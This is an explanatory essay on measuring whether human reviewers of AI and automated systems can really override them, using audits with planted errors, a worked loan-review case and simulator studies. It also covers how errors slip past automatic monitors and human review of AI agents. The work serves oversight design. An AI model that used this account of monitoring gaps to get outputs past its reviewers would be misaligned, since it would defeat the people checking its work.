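In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to focusing on one person and one machine. Professionals develop their judgement by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and software that sounds certain may discourage them from asking anyone else. This is difficult to measure, but it is a good reason not to audit reviewers only one at a time. A team that discusses its hard cases may catch errors that each member would miss alone.

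### Six requirements to measure

Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. An inspector has to be more specific. The proposals, together with the evidence on drivers and reviewers, suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | What to measure | Sign of a nominal override |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Time budget compared with the slowest responses | The company planned for the average response |
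| Independent information | Share of cases the person can decide with the system's output hidden | The person sees only the system's own summary |
| Manageable workload | Minutes available per case compared with minutes a careful check takes | The day is too short to read the files |
| Freedom from penalty | Difference in effort, pay and appraisal between accepting and rejecting | Accepting takes a click, rejecting takes a report |
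| Safe state | Harm that follows a stop at a bad moment | Stopping the system leaves the danger in place |
| Liability matched to control | Person's share of the liability compared with the share of harm they could prevent | The person answers for errors they could not have seen |

The time budget has to cover the slow tail of responses, and the system needs a way to cope with people who never respond.

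The penalty for overriding an AI system can be as small as extra paperwork. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could explain their decision well. A company that wants reasons on record can ask staff for a sentence whether they accept or override the output, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing. Older guidance from Britain's ICO also told organisations to give staff the authority, incentives and support to override AI systems.

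Matching liability to control requires estimating what the person could have done. If a file reveals only 60% of the software's errors, even a perfect reader would miss the other 40%, and the employer should be liable for those. *Don't blame me* recommends that designers ensure overseers have a meaningful choice and can prevent a bad outcome.

### An audit with planted errors

An inspector can check most of these requirements by looking at rotas, screens and contracts. Finding out whether the person catches errors takes an experiment in the workplace:

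1. Choose cases with a clear right answer. Kozlovski argues that the relevant reasons sometimes favour no single option, and a reviewer should not fail an audit over a case that would divide experts.
2. Turn some of them into errors by changing the system's output. Vary how serious and how obvious the errors are.
3. Mix the errors into the ordinary work at a low rate, such as one case in 100.
4. Record the share of planted errors the reviewer catches, the share of correct outputs they overturn, and the time from each output to its correction.
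5. Intercept any planted errors the reviewer misses before they affect anyone.
6. Have an expert recheck a random sample of approved cases without seeing the output or the reviewer's decision. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Experiments on AI reviewers show why the errors planted in an audit have to vary. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly all the AI systems that checked scientific papers caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Several AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. People may miss different things, but an audit that plants only wrong figures could not show whether they notice missing information.

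Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored very well. An audit of human reviewers has the same weakness if it leaves out false overrides.

Testers also have to plant errors at the start of the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. It proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and counting those that get past both the automatic monitors and the people. If reviewers catch 95% of the errors they see, but half of all errors never reach them, the process catches only 47.5%. The paper also divides response time into the waits for an automatic flag, a human review and a fix, so that a company can see whether its reviewers are slow or receive cases late.

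Asking reviewers how well they are doing cannot replace testing their performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a programming agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to check that reviewers make a real contribution. Such audits are still voluntary in most fields.

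### Why 59 errors

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a reviewer catches at least 95% of errors. If the true catch rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. A worse reviewer would have an even smaller chance. A reviewer who catches all 59 therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence, because someone below the standard would manage this less than one time in 20. The general formula is

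*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*c*)

where *c* is the catch rate to be shown. The auditor can allow one miss by planting more errors.

| Catch rate to show | Errors needed, all caught | Errors needed, one missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good reviewers will often fail the test. Someone who catches 98% of errors on average has only about a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a single miss does not prove that a reviewer falls short. The auditor has to choose the number of errors and the permitted misses beforehand, because adding errors until the reviewer passes would make the result meaningless.

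The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones and that catching one does not make the next easier to catch. A reviewer who finds 59 altered payslips may not be as good at finding other kinds of error. If ten reviewers split the 59 errors between them, the result describes the team as a whole, and one careless reviewer could go unnoticed.

The same arithmetic applies to false overrides. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer overturns no more than 1% of correct outputs, an auditor needs to test the reviewer on 299 correct outputs and find that none are overturned.

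### Reviewers who know about the test

Employers will usually have to tell staff that some cases are tests, and staff would soon find out anyway. People who expect a test are probably more careful than usual, so if the audit lasts two weeks a year, the catch rate may overstate how well they do during the rest of the year.

One solution is to plant errors all year round, so that the extra care reviewers take when tested becomes part of their ordinary job, as in Yin and colleagues' proposal to pay workers for finding planted errors. The auditor can still check whether testing changes reviewers' performance by having an expert recheck approved cases from periods with and without planted errors. If reviewers miss more real errors when there is no test, the audit overstates how well they normally catch errors.

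Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If the auditor always swaps two digits, reviewers will look for swapped digits and skim the rest. Reusing the system's own past mistakes makes the planted cases harder to recognise.

People who expect planted errors can also reject too many correct outputs, especially if managers punish every miss. The auditor should therefore compare false overrides before and after the planting begins. If most of the staff miss the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the workload than the people.

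### A loan reviewer with 200 files a day

A hypothetical bank employs one reviewer to check 200 loan applications a day. The software recommends approving 175 and refusing 25, but three of the approvals and five of the refusals are wrong. The reviewer works seven hours, which allows 2.1 minutes per file, although reading a file properly takes about 12. The screen shows the recommendation and the software's summary of the applicant's finances. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting one requires a written report and counts against the reviewer in the annual appraisal. The reviewer is answerable for every decision they sign.

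The bank plants 60 errors over 30 working days, and the reviewer catches 15 of them, or 25%. The reviewer also overturns 1% of the correct recommendations. On a typical day, they therefore fix two errors and create about two new ones. Having a reviewer gives the bank someone else to blame for mistakes, but it would make almost the same number without one.

The bank then redesigns the job. The reviewer now reads 35 files a day: all 25 refusals, five approvals that simple rules flag as unusual, and five random approvals. The reviewer sees the payslips and bank statements first, and the software's recommendation only after recording a decision. Accepting or rejecting the recommendation requires a one-sentence reason, and rejections no longer affect the reviewer's appraisal.

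These 35 applicants hear nothing until the reviewer has finished, so a difficult file can wait until the next day. If the same error keeps appearing, the reviewer can pause all automatic approvals, which delays some loans but does little other harm. The bank accepts liability for the files nobody reads and for errors that no one could detect from the documents.

In a second audit, the reviewer catches 54 of 60 planted errors (90%) in the files they read and overturns 2% of the correct recommendations. The rules pick out one of the three wrong approvals, so six of the day's eight errors reach the reviewer.

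| On a typical day | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files read | 200 | 35 |
| Minutes per file | 2.1 | 12 |
| Errors in those files | 8 | 6 |
| Errors caught | 2 | 5.4 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Errors left among all 200 decisions | 7.9 | 3.2 |

The bank now makes less than half as many mistakes with the same number of staff. Longer reading time is probably not the only reason. About one in six of the files now contains an error, up from one in 25, and people are better at finding things that are less rare.

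The override still falls short of a 95% standard. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors they see but only about 68% of the day's errors, because two wrong approvals usually go through unread. The bank could hire five more reviewers and have people spend 12 minutes reading each of the 200 files. At the same rates, they would catch 7.2 of the eight errors but overturn 3.8 correct recommendations, so 4.6 errors a day would remain instead of 3.2. The extra staff would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more harm than a false override.

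The five random approvals each day rarely contain an error, but the bank can use them to estimate how many errors it is missing. Over 250 working days, the reviewer reads 1,250 of them, and at the current rate about 15 would be wrong. If the number were much higher, the bank would need to change its rules for picking out unusual approvals.

After the redesign, the bank also has to follow the legal rules for automated decisions, because the 165 approvals that nobody reads are now openly automated. But many of the old decisions may already have counted as automated, since the ICO's *meaningful human involvement* treats rubber-stamped rejections that way.

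### When the criteria cannot be met

Some systems fail too fast, or produce too much output, for a human override to work, however the operator's job is redesigned. An automatic stop is the obvious replacement if the system has a safe state and a sensor can detect the danger. Its drawback is false alarms. A warehouse robot that stops for anything in its path also stops for a drifting plastic bag, and staff who are tired of restarting it may switch the sensor off. Someone also has to test regularly that the sensor still works.

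Another option is to let the person do the work and have the machine monitor them. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, with 91 students in a simple driving simulator in Delft. Some supervised an automated car. Others drove themselves, with a backup that took over when a camera detected that they were looking away. In some versions, the backup took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. A comparison group drove without any automation. Everyone did a memory task on a laptop during the drive, which lasted less than three minutes and included two surprise obstacles, a fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle.

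Students who supervised the automation did nothing about 16 of 52 obstacles. Students who drove with an automated backup failed to notice or try to avoid only three of 102, which suggests that people pay more attention when they are driving. But their cars hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while students who drove without automation hit none.

Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to artefacts of the experiment. In 18 of these, the simulated system malfunctioned. In the other 19, the student tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the backup. Calling those 19 artefacts is generous, because a backup that keeps the steering while the driver tries to swerve creates a new override problem. A programming mistake also doubled the time that students could look away before the backup reacted. The experiment supports keeping drivers busy with driving, but it does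 not show that this backup would make them safer.

The driver also has to give up the convenience of being driven. Versions that took over whenever the driver looked away slowed the car so often that it covered about a fifth less distance than versions that waited for a hazard. Automatic emergency braking is a simpler backup that intervenes much less and has a far better record on real roads.

When there are too many cases to check, people can review fewer and choose them better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

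*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a full check is worthwhile. If checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours of work, a full check saves time on average only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 divided by 600). Partial checks are faster but miss some errors. In one test, an AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when it looked up one of a draft's nine figures, 48% when it looked up three, and all of them when it looked up all nine.

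How much human review an AI system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second gave better signs of when it was wrong.

When reviewers check only selected cases, errors in the others go through. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Even when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised that number to 27, because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error. The bank's reviewer reads five random approvals for the same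 reason.

Institutional oversight shifts the main check from individual cases to the system as a whole. An agency tests the system before buying it, as Green proposes, and then tracks the results for everyone it affects. This can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see, such as refusals that fall mostly on one neighbourhood. But it takes skilled staff and good data, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late. Next year's evaluation won't help someone who loses their benefits this week, so the agency still needs an appeals office with the power to reverse decisions. *Data Governance* suggests combining the approaches, with a person approving only decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

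The last option is not to use the system. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible, but doing without a system can do more harm than people expect. Suppose an AI misses 4% of tumours and doctors working alone miss 8%. A hospital that rejected the AI because nobody could reliably catch its mistakes would miss twice as many tumours. It would do better to use the AI, say openly that its doctors are not a dependable check on it, and take responsibility for the AI's errors.

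The case for waiting is much stronger when a single error could be catastrophic and irreversible. A targeting system that proposes strikes faster than officers can verify them may be more accurate on average than the officers. But if it mistakes a school for a barracks, a later appeal can't undo the strike. To wait for verification, the military would have to strike fewer targets, or strike them later, and accept that some would escape.
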